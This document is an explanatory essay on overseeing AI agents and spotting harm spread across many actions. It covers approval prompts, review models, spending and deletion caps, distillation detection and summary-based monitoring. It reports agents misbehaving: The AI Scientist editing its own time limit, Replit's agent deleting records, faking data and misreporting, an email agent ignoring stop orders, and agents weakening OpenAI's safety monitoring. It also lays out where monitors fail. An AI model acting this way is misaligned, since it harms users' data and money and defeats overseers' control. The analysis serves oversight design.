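SocioHack's model only wrote plans, but companies now let AI agents carry theirs out. An agent acts through *tools*, functions that ordinary software performs for it, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a payment. The model requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses it to choose its next step. A long task can involve hundreds of requests, and developers have made it possible for somebody to refuse each one.

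### Prompts, standing permissions and a second model

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves or rejects most commands before they run. The user can also choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which creates a standing permission. According to Anthropic, giving this answer for a command that runs a project's tests permits the same command, with any options, in all future sessions on that project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

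A user who grants a standing permission approves a whole category of commands before the agent has written them. This is harmless enough for running tests. But a user can also permit every command that starts with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

In the newest option, a second model reviews the agent's actions. Claude Code's version, *auto mode*, became the default for most subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent can read files and edit most project files without review. The second model checks most other actions and blocks any that go beyond the user's request or seem to follow hostile instructions.

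Codex's *auto-review* sends an action to a second model only when the action would leave the *sandbox*, a restricted area in which the agent can act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the second model, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

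### What the approval rates show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the Cigna doctors' signatures, that approval rate could mean that people aren't reading what they approve or that nearly all of it is fine. Anthropic tested this by paying 1,053 people to work on a coding task and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

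Anthropic was evaluating a product it sells, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But their attention also declined as they worked. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although they had no less at stake by then.

Auto mode did worse in an earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The second model missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

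Frequent prompts also drive people to grant broad permissions, so that one careless decision can cover many actions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Auto mode sets these rules aside. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

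These tests measured how well people and models catch a single dangerous action, so they provide little evidence about how well either would catch harm spread across many actions that each look safe.

### How much one approval can cover

A command that changes one customer's address can differ by only a few characters from one that changes ten thousand addresses. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on shared computers). A hurried user might have approved that command as readily as one to stop a single program.

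The software also has to determine where one action ends and the next begins. If an agent joins several commands together, Claude Code's permission rules check each part, so permission to run tests doesn't extend to whatever follows them. The second model treats the whole chain as one action, because the commands may be dangerous in combination. In a feature called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that uses many tools, and the second model reviews the program once rather than each tool use. The number of approvals therefore doesn't reliably show how much an agent has changed.

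### A thousand refunds of $60

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds under $100 without approval. The agent misreads a delivery report and refunds 1,000 customers $60 each. The shop loses $60,000 without any review, even though nobody split a larger payment to avoid one.

A daily limit of $5,000 would stop the agent after 83 refunds of $60, because the next would bring the total from $4,980 to $5,040. However, the same limit would delay legitimate refunds if the shop recalled a faulty kettle and owed 200 customers $60 each. The agent could pay 83 of them on the first day, and the other 117 would have to wait until a later day or until a person raised the limit.

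| Limit | Mistaken refunds on the first day | Kettle refunds delayed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 each, no daily total | 1,000 ($60,000) | None |
| $20,000 a day | 333 ($19,980) | None |
| $5,000 a day | 83 ($4,980) | 117 |
| $1,000 a day | 16 ($960) | 184 |

The shop could set the total a little above what it reaches on its busiest ordinary day and have someone available to approve more during a recall. The delay would then depend mainly on how quickly that person answers.

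Reaching the limit should also alert someone. Otherwise the agent would resume each morning and finish all 1,000 mistaken refunds on the thirteenth day. A monthly limit would help, as would applying limits to the combined refunds of all the shop's agents, since ten agents with separate daily limits of $5,000 could pay out almost $50,000 a day.

### When the agent can change the refund policy

Suppose the agent can also edit the refund policy. The shop gives refunds for parcels that arrive more than ten days late, and the agent changes this to one day. The edit costs nothing and changes only one record, so neither the $100 limit nor the daily total prevents it. The daily total would slow the resulting payments, but the shop would still owe customers the promised refunds.

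Who must approve a policy change should depend on its likely effects, not on the size of the edit. The shop could apply both versions of the policy to its orders from the last three months. If the old policy produced 200 refunds and the new one would have produced 900, the extra 700 would cost $42,000. The change should then need approval from someone with authority to spend $42,000 a quarter. The estimate and the approval might take a day or two, which is tolerable for a policy that rarely changes.

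A new policy can also do harm without costing the shop anything. If the agent made all late parcels ineligible for refunds, 200 customers would lose theirs and the shop would spend less. The estimate should therefore count the people who would lose something as well as the money the shop would pay.

The agent shouldn't be able to change its own limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The shop should keep the $100 and $5,000 limits somewhere the agent has no permission to edit.

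Auto mode's default rules block some changes of this kind, such as an agent editing its own permission settings or switching a live *feature flag*, a setting that can turn part of a product on or off for many users at once.

### Budgets in payment protocols

Some agent payment systems already include cumulative limits. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. The Alliance announced the contribution in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026).

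Under AP2, an agent pays by presenting a *mandate*, a signed digital authorisation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets the user approve either an exact purchase or a set of constraints within which the agent can shop alone. Approving each purchase gives the user more control, but the agent has to wait for each answer and may miss a limited offer.

The constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a maximum for each payment and a separate budget for all payments under the mandate. Before approving a payment, the software adds it to the amount already spent and refuses it if the sum exceeds the budget. The specification's examples include a maximum of $100.50 per payment, 12 monthly payments and a budget of $1,000. If a user combined these, the agent could make nine payments of $100.50, but the software would refuse a tenth because it would bring the total to $1,005.

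The budget is optional, though. A mandate for any number of payments of up to $100 each would have the same gap as the shop's original rule. A budget also covers only one mandate, so a user who signs five mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has authorised $5,000.

Dakota, a payments company, lets customers give an AI agent a separate budget for each payee. Adding a payee would raise the total the agent could spend without anyone approving a larger amount, so Dakota requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a customer can do so. It also doesn't let customers change the time window of an existing mandate, because that would move past payments into different periods.

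Limits on running totals are harder to enforce when several payments happen at once. Two agents might each find $100 left in a shared budget and each try to spend $60. Dakota warns that checking the remaining budget doesn't reserve any of it, so an agent's payment can still be refused. The system also refuses payments when it can't calculate the total spent. This protects the budget, but a fault in the records can block a payment the customer wanted.

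### Caps on records, expiry dates and previews

Spending limits don't stop an agent from deleting data. Huang describes an investor who used an agent from the software company Replit to build a product on top of a contacts database. The investor had written important restrictions in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives.

A cap of 100 deletions per command could have prevented most of that loss. Many databases can make a change provisionally, count the records affected and cancel the change if there are too many. This works even if the person or model reviewing the command misunderstood it. The cap should also apply to each day's total, because an agent working through the database 100 records at a time would delete all 1,206 in 13 commands.

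The same cap would block useful work, such as adding a country code to 50,000 phone numbers, until somebody approved an exception. Auto mode instead blocks certain kinds of deletion, including mass deletion from cloud storage. It also blocks some deletions when the second model can't determine what they would remove, but the agent can retry by naming the exact location. This adds a step but usually doesn't stop the agent from finishing the task.

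Expiry dates limit how long a forgotten permission stays in force. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. If a job takes longer than expected, the permission may expire overnight and leave the agent idle until someone can renew it. An expiry date also does little to limit how many actions a fast agent takes, since an agent issuing one refund a second would issue 1,000 in under 17 minutes.

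A preview shows the whole result before anything happens. "This will delete 1,206 of 1,300 contacts" is much easier to judge than a line of code. But for a large change, preparing the preview can take nearly as long as making the change, and the data may be different by the time the user approves. People will also stop reading previews if they see one for every small edit. Previews are probably best kept for changes that are large or hard to undo.

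### Approving a plan and checking the result

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes changes before editing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Part of the gap may be because a plan contains more to disagree with, and because users can reject one to ask for improvements. Still, a person who reads one plan carefully probably has more influence over the result than one who approves 50 commands by reflex.

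A plan is most useful if someone can check the result against it afterwards. "Refund the 200 customers who bought the faulty kettle, at $60 each" specifies who should receive money and how much, while "Deal with the complaints about kettles" specifies neither. Huang describes a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task to an agent only if software can verify the outcome. That would prevent some bad surprises but also exclude a lot of useful work, such as finding out why sales have fallen.

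Claude Code does review some completed sequences of actions. When one agent delegates part of a task to a helper agent, a separate model checks the helper's actions as the helper works and reviews the work as a whole at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent receives the helper's report with a warning attached. By then the helper may already have deleted a file or sent an email, so the final review can't replace limits on actions that are hard to reverse.

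Checking only the final product isn't always enough either. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Experts have to spend time finding these errors, which reduces the time that agents save. Passi and Singh also argue that agents lose much of their value if people have to review every action.

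### Mistakes and intent

The refund agent is hypothetical, but Huang describes two real incidents besides the one at Replit. Amazon's coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. A researcher at Meta asked an agent to sort her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She told it several times to stop, but it continued until she shut down the program.

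None of these accounts shows an agent deliberately dividing its work to stay below a limit. Replit's agent did create 4,000 fake user records and wrongly tell the investor that the deleted data was unrecoverable. Huang writes that it created the records to cover the damage, but this is an inference, and a model can also produce false data and statements by mistake.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may take more initiative than the user wanted, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic attributed the past internal incidents it described to excess initiative, and said it was not then seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's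 safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

A cap on the daily total stops an agent after 83 refunds, whether it is confused or deceptive, but the shop needs to know the cause before deciding what to do next. A clearer instruction may be enough for an agent that misread a report but would be a poor response to one that deliberately misled the shop.

### What the EU AI Act requires

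Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, monitor their operation, disregard or override their output, and stop them. The article doesn't mention sequences of actions or cumulative limits, and it doesn't specify how much a single approval may cover.

A regulator could reasonably argue that monitoring a system's "operation" includes looking at the combined effect of its actions, because nobody can notice a gradual failure from one command. A company could reply that it asks a person to approve every command and provides a stop button. The article's wording allows both arguments.

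The question won't arise for many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and eight areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice. The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

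Article 73 separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on this duty for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single event. One case they say this misses is that of pricing programs at German petrol stations, which pushed prices up by reacting to one another without an explicit agreement. If the final guidelines take the same approach, a hospital's supplier might have to report an agent that deleted 10,000 patient records at once, but not one that corrupted ten a day for three years.

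## AI developers' monitoring across many conversations and accounts

A company that sells access to an AI model may not know which of its customers are working together, so it can't always cap their combined use the way a shop can cap its own agents' daily refunds. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and of using those exchanges to improve their own models.

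### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer collects questions, has the stronger "teacher" model answer them, discards the poor answers and trains a "student" model to produce the good ones. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the developer can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

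Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distilling US AI models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train an Alibaba model. Distillation can cheaply pass on selected skills from a leading model, though it can't reproduce everything that model does.

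Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission, which its terms of service forbid. It argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. The worry is reasonable, though Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from training on its product.

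### What one account shows

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Someone who asks Claude 20 questions a day would reach that number in about five weeks, and a small company's customer service program might reach it in an afternoon.

The requests looked ordinary too. In an approximate example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". A real analyst could easily send the same request. Neither the request nor the answer harms anyone, so a reviewer who checked all 16 million exchanges one at a time could properly approve most of them.

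Individual accounts differ widely from the overall average. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, through "hundreds" of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000 accounts, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. A limit on each account might catch some of them, along with many busy, legitimate customers. It would do little about small projects, since eight accounts at the overall average could supply the 5,000 answers used in Shanghai.

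### Signals that appear only across accounts

Suppose 500 accounts each send 40 requests for data analysis on the same day. On its own, each account looks like it belongs to a busy analyst. A program that compares the accounts might find that 480 of them use nearly the same wording, start within a minute of each other and pay with the same three cards.

Any one of these signs could be innocent. Similar wording might come from a popular template, and an employer might pay for all its staff's accounts with one card. Several signs together are harder to explain innocently, and statistical tests can help estimate how likely the combination is to arise by chance. Anthropic says it found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among DeepSeek's accounts. Anthropic also looks for large volumes of repetitive requests about the few skills most useful for training a model.

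Changes in accounts' behavior over time can also reveal coordination. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts it attributes to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A single customer might switch that quickly out of enthusiasm, but thousands of accounts switching together suggests that someone is directing them.

Even strong evidence that accounts are working together doesn't show who runs them. To identify the operators, Anthropic relied on network addresses and *request metadata*, the technical details sent with each request. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with that company's public product plans.

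### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic published totals and described its evidence, but it didn't publish records that outsiders could check. There are good reasons to withhold such records, which could expose other customers' data and show distillers what to change. But readers must still rely on a company's account of its competitors. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

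The documents Reuters found are independent evidence that Chinese developers train models on answers from American models. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba's researchers described training on answers from two OpenAI models. The documents don't show who ran the 24,000 accounts.

The Hacker News called it illegal for competitors to acquire capabilities through distillation, but Reuters reported that distillation isn't illegal. Using Claude's answers to train a competing model without permission breaks Anthropic's terms, and American officials have warned that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

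Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers. In June 2026 it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September it attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them, and the daily averages below are calculated from those figures.

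| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The choice of time window affects the ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The higher average could be because Anthropic counted only DeepSeek's busiest two weeks.

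These counts also depend on how many accounts the developer has linked. The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, yet the second is five times the first. Alibaba's use may have risen steeply in the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to it by September.

### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, published an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models since at least late 2024. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as well as the three laboratories in Anthropic's February post. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies acknowledged that distillation is common but called these companies' version of it "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". They also wrote that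 the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and accuses the United States of double standards because American companies have disclosed extensively distilling Chinese models. It also says that some American companies abuse their market position by imposing unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions.

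The charge of double standards has some merit. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally. But the ministry also says that China's open models are available to companies everywhere, so an American company wouldn't need false accounts to distil one.

The ministry had made a similar argument in the summer, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Chinese papers that Reuters found.

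People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic can't settle this from its logs, because they record Claude's answers but not what anyone later did with them.

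### Summarising the summaries

Anthropic had faced the general problem earlier, when it launched *computer use* in October 2024. This feature lets Claude operate a computer, for instance by clicking buttons on a website. A user who asks for clicks may be testing a site or running a *click farm*, which cheats advertisers with ad clicks that don't come from real customers.

AI developers usually monitor their models with *classifiers*, programs that score each interaction for signs of harm. The developers can then calculate what share of a user's interactions broke the rules. If a click farm makes 5,000 clicks and none breaks a rule by itself, that share is zero.

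In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a method Anthropic had added for such cases. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads one interaction, including any screenshots, and writes a short structured summary of what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how that person uses Claude. The report cites some typical interactions.
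3. The model assigns the report to a tier of harm, using descriptions and examples that Anthropic has supplied. The tier helps decide which reports people review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

Summarizing each interaction first makes it possible for the model to review many of them together. A single interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Three hundred interactions of 100,000 tokens each total 30 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. If each summary is 300 tokens long, all 300 summaries total only 90,000 tokens.

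Suppose each of the 300 summaries describes the same user having Claude open a page and click one button. Together they might show that every button was an advertisement, the pages belonged to a few sites, and the user never asked whether anything worked. Someone testing a website would more likely try different buttons on one site and ask about errors. The model could flag this as possible advertising fraud and cite six of the clicks. The reviewer might still find that an advertising company had hired the user to check its links.

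Anthropic also tells the model to flag obvious harm that its instructions don't describe, which is how the system picked up attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Excluding activity by people Anthropic knew were testing its safeguards, the worst behaviour it had found by early 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### How the method differs from Clio

Clio, another Anthropic system, also summarises interactions, but it then groups similar ones from many users to give a broad view of what people use Claude for. Hierarchical summarization examines one user at a time in detail and is meant to find people whose accounts may need action. Only Anthropic's Safeguards team uses it.

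Neither system, as Sumers and colleagues describe it, would be enough to find a distillation campaign. Reports on 24,000 separate users might each describe someone who likes data analysis. Clio might reveal a surprisingly large cluster of such requests, but many unconnected people can want the same thing. Anthropic would first have to link the accounts through payments, timing or other signals, and could then summarise the group as if it were one user. In its February post, Anthropic says it has built separate tools to detect coordinated accounts.

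### How well the summaries work

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries with minor faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote the summaries.

There is less evidence about the reports on users, which matter more for finding click farms. Sumers and colleagues call these reports "highly reliable" and measured their precision and recall, but don't give the results. Recall, here the share of harmful users that the system flagged, is particularly hard to measure because reviewers opened the original conversations only when a report already looked suspicious. If a report described a click farm as an innocent tester, reviewers would have had no reason to open the conversations.

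In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on tasks with known answers. They gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting all of a system's logs. The agents ran on nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The monitors were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.

The monitors caught 77% of the harmful tasks on average. GPT-4o caught the most, at about 81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the fewest, at about 72%. Tian and colleagues call this measure accuracy, but they give no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4o was better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones or just flagged more tasks overall.

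The same monitors caught about 94% of a second set of 52 harmful requests, most of which, such as writing fake news, needed only one answer. Harm that develops over several steps was harder to detect. In one task, an agent copied a user's pictures into a folder called "upload". A monitor given only the commands classified this as harmless, as it would be if the user were making a backup. When the monitor was also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning, it identified the copying as preparation to steal the pictures.

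Hierarchical summaries improved the results by up to 13%. That was the largest improvement, so it would be wrong to add it to the average of 77. The published comparison tested two monitors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, on a single agent, and the newer monitor improved more. Current models may well do better.

The test also differs from Anthropic's use of the method because no task required the monitor to connect hundreds of separate conversations or recognise that several accounts belonged together. Each task had at most 15 steps and an openly harmful goal. The summaries did help the monitor connect steps within a task, which is some evidence that summarising helps with detecting patterns.

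### What summaries lose

If 4% of summaries are inaccurate, a report based on 300 of them relies on about 12 bad ones. Random mistakes wouldn't hide a click farm, because the other 288 would still show the pattern, but a repeated omission could hide it completely. If every summary records that Claude "clicked a button on a shopping site" but omits that the button was an advertisement, the model writing the report can't detect the ad clicks.

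A summary of general patterns can also leave out a rare event. Someone might use Claude for 299 ordinary tasks and one attempt to break into a neighbour's email. Anthropic therefore uses summaries alongside classifiers, which can detect the attempt without information about the other 299 tasks.

Summaries are likely to omit exact wording and timing as well. Requests from two accounts may both be summarized as "asked for an analysis of sales data", even though they shared an unusual sentence and arrived in the same second. Those details might link the two accounts, so a program for detecting coordination needs the original records.

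Extra context can also make a monitor too lenient. In another task, an agent overheated a computer's processor and then shut the machine down. The monitor with access only to the commands flagged them, but the one that also had the agent's reasoning classified them as a legitimate stress test. A fluent summary could mislead a reviewer in the same way, so reviewers have good reason to read the original conversations before banning anyone.

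### The privacy cost of joining conversations

A month of one user's conversations can reveal more than any single conversation. Someone might ask Claude about a medicine's side effects, then for directions to a hospital, and a week later for help with a will. A report that combines these requests could suggest a serious illness the user never mentioned.

Anthropic gives summaries of conversations the same access controls as the conversations themselves. This limits who can learn about a user's illness, for example, but the software may still have inferred it. Having people search unflagged conversations for unexpected harm would also intrude on privacy, because strangers would read the private messages of users who had done nothing suspicious. Sumers and colleagues reject this approach for that reason, and because there are far too many conversations to read.

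A developer could reduce the intrusion by looking for coordination in payment and timing records before it reads any conversations. After a few weeks, it could also delete reports that raise no concern. Deleting them would make slow patterns harder to find, such as a click farm that operates one day a month.

### When monitoring links the wrong people

Suppose a statistics teacher gives 300 students the same data-analysis prompt, and most of them use it from the university's network on the night before a deadline. Their requests would share wording, timing and network addresses, so a developer that relied only on those signals might ban the whole class. The students' payment details would probably differ, though, and their requests would stop after the deadline.

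A test that rarely links accounts by mistake will make many false links if it compares enough pairs. A developer with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so a test that wrongly links one pair in a billion will make about 500 false links. A single false link can join two large groups, as when a freelancer works for two companies and appears to connect all their staff.

How much a false link matters depends on what the developer does next. The advisory recommends, among other things, that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could make the answers less useful for training without revealing what the developer had detected. But The Next Web points out that customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers with no way of knowing. Danny Mekić could discover X's secret restriction because his account was missing from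 search results, whereas a customer who receives a slightly worse analysis has nothing to compare it with.

In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for using invisible safeguards on its Fable 5 model and called them "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). These safeguards apparently had a purpose other than stopping distillation. Anthropic had chosen them partly because it could target them narrowly and affect few legitimate users. That is a real advantage, but the few people affected had no way to know about the safeguards and complain.

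More visible measures also burden ordinary customers. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results in October, new safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Some legitimate developers had to change their software, and the classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. At that rate, up to 10,000 of every 10 million harmless requests could fail. Customers can see when a request is blocked, so they can try again or complain.

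### Activity spread over several companies

Even a developer that links accounts perfectly sees only its own customers' activity. If a laboratory collects 9 million answers in equal parts from Claude, GPT and Gemini, each company sees 3 million. Smaller projects are harder to detect because each company's share may look like ordinary use. Cloud providers and services that resell access to several models may each hold another part of the record.

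A user could also split a click farm between two companies' agents, with one finding advertisements and the other clicking on them. The first company would see what looks like market research, and the second would see only half of its usual evidence.

A CISA advisory recommends that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their findings, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and that some industry partners had seen the same actors on their own systems. This sharing is looser than the US system for cash, in which banks must by law send reports to one government database.

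Sharing also spreads mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly linked the statistics students and other companies relied on its list, the students could lose access to every leading model at once. Competitors that exchange lists of suspects could also use them to shut out a rival, which would partly support the Chinese ministry's complaint about monopoly. It would be safer to share a narrow indicator, such as a payment card used by hundreds of accounts, and have each company check its own records before acting. Customers should also be able to find out which company first reported them, so they can correct any mistake at its source.

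Sharing information would not cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because no company receives the requests. A click farm using such a model would leave traces mainly with the advertisers and websites it cheated, and they would have to add up the clicks themselves.

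## Statistical methods for judging many decisions together

The simplest way to detect harm spread over many small acts is to add them up, as an advertiser might do with suspicious clicks. This works only if the advertiser knows which clicks belong together and how long to keep counting. Methods that look for unusual patterns instead of totals require less of this knowledge, but they produce different errors.

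### Counting layoffs over 90 days

To add up decisions, an overseer chooses a window of w days and a threshold T. If xᵢ is the size of the decision made on day tᵢ, the total on day t is:

S(t) = Σ xᵢ, for all decisions with t − w < tᵢ ≤ t

Review begins when the total, S(t), reaches the threshold, T. With a *fixed* window, the overseer calculates the total only on set dates, such as the last day of each quarter. With a *rolling* window, the overseer recalculates it every day.

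Suppose a factory with 120 full-time workers lays off 30 of them on 20 March and another 30 on 10 April, and the threshold for review is 50 layoffs. Counting by fixed quarters gives two totals of 30, so neither triggers a review. A rolling 90-day window gives a total of 60, which does. England's quarterly felling allowance has the same gap.

American law counts layoffs together over a rolling window. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A mass layoff usually means that at least 50 full-time workers, and at least 33% of those at the site, lose their jobs within 30 days. Under the U.S. Code's *Notice required before plant closings and mass layoffs* (2021), smaller groups laid off at one site count together if their total exceeds the minimum within any 90-day period. The factory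 would therefore owe notice to all 60 workers. To check whether notice is required, an employer should look at layoffs 90 days ahead and 90 days back, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989).

The employer can still avoid having the groups counted together by proving that they had "separate and distinct actions and causes" and that it wasn't trying to evade the Act. For example, one group might have been laid off because a customer cancelled an order in March, and another because a machine broke beyond repair in April. It makes sense to put this burden on the employer, because workers can find out how many people were laid off but can't see the internal records that would show why.

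Employers can also get around a rolling window by spacing out layoffs. Under the WARN Act's 90-day window, a large employer could lay off 49 people every 91 days, or 196 in a year, without giving notice. A one-year window would prevent this, but it would also combine largely unrelated layoffs. The Department of Labor can't enforce the Act, so workers, unions or local governments have to add up the layoffs themselves and sue.

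### Dismissals before and after a worker's own

When a dismissed worker complains, a court also has to decide where to place the window for counting dismissals. Suppose the threshold is ten dismissals in 90 days. A company dismisses five people, a sixth 40 days later, and another five 40 days after that. If the sixth worker complains, the court finds six dismissals whether it counts back or forward from that worker's dismissal. A 90-day window that covers both sides contains all 11, which is over the threshold.

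The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *Marclean*, a case from Barcelona. Marclean Technologies dismissed a worker, whom the court calls UQ, on 31 May 2018. On 15 August, 76 days later, 29 people left the company and it stopped trading. All 29 had handed in resignation letters, but another company hired them the next day, and the Barcelona court thought they hadn't really chosen to leave. Spanish judges normally counted only dismissals in the 90 days before the disputed one, and counted later dismissals only if the employer had acted abusively, so the 29 departures didn't help UQ's case.

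In November 2020 the Court of Justice held that national courts must use the 90-day period that includes the worker's dismissal and contains the most dismissals. Poland had suggested starting the period at the first dismissal in the employer's plan. Bobek (2020), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 11 June 2020*, advised the court against this, because an employer that kept its plan secret would deprive its workers of protection. He thought the rules should apply once the number of dismissals was high enough, "regardless of the subjective intention of the employer".

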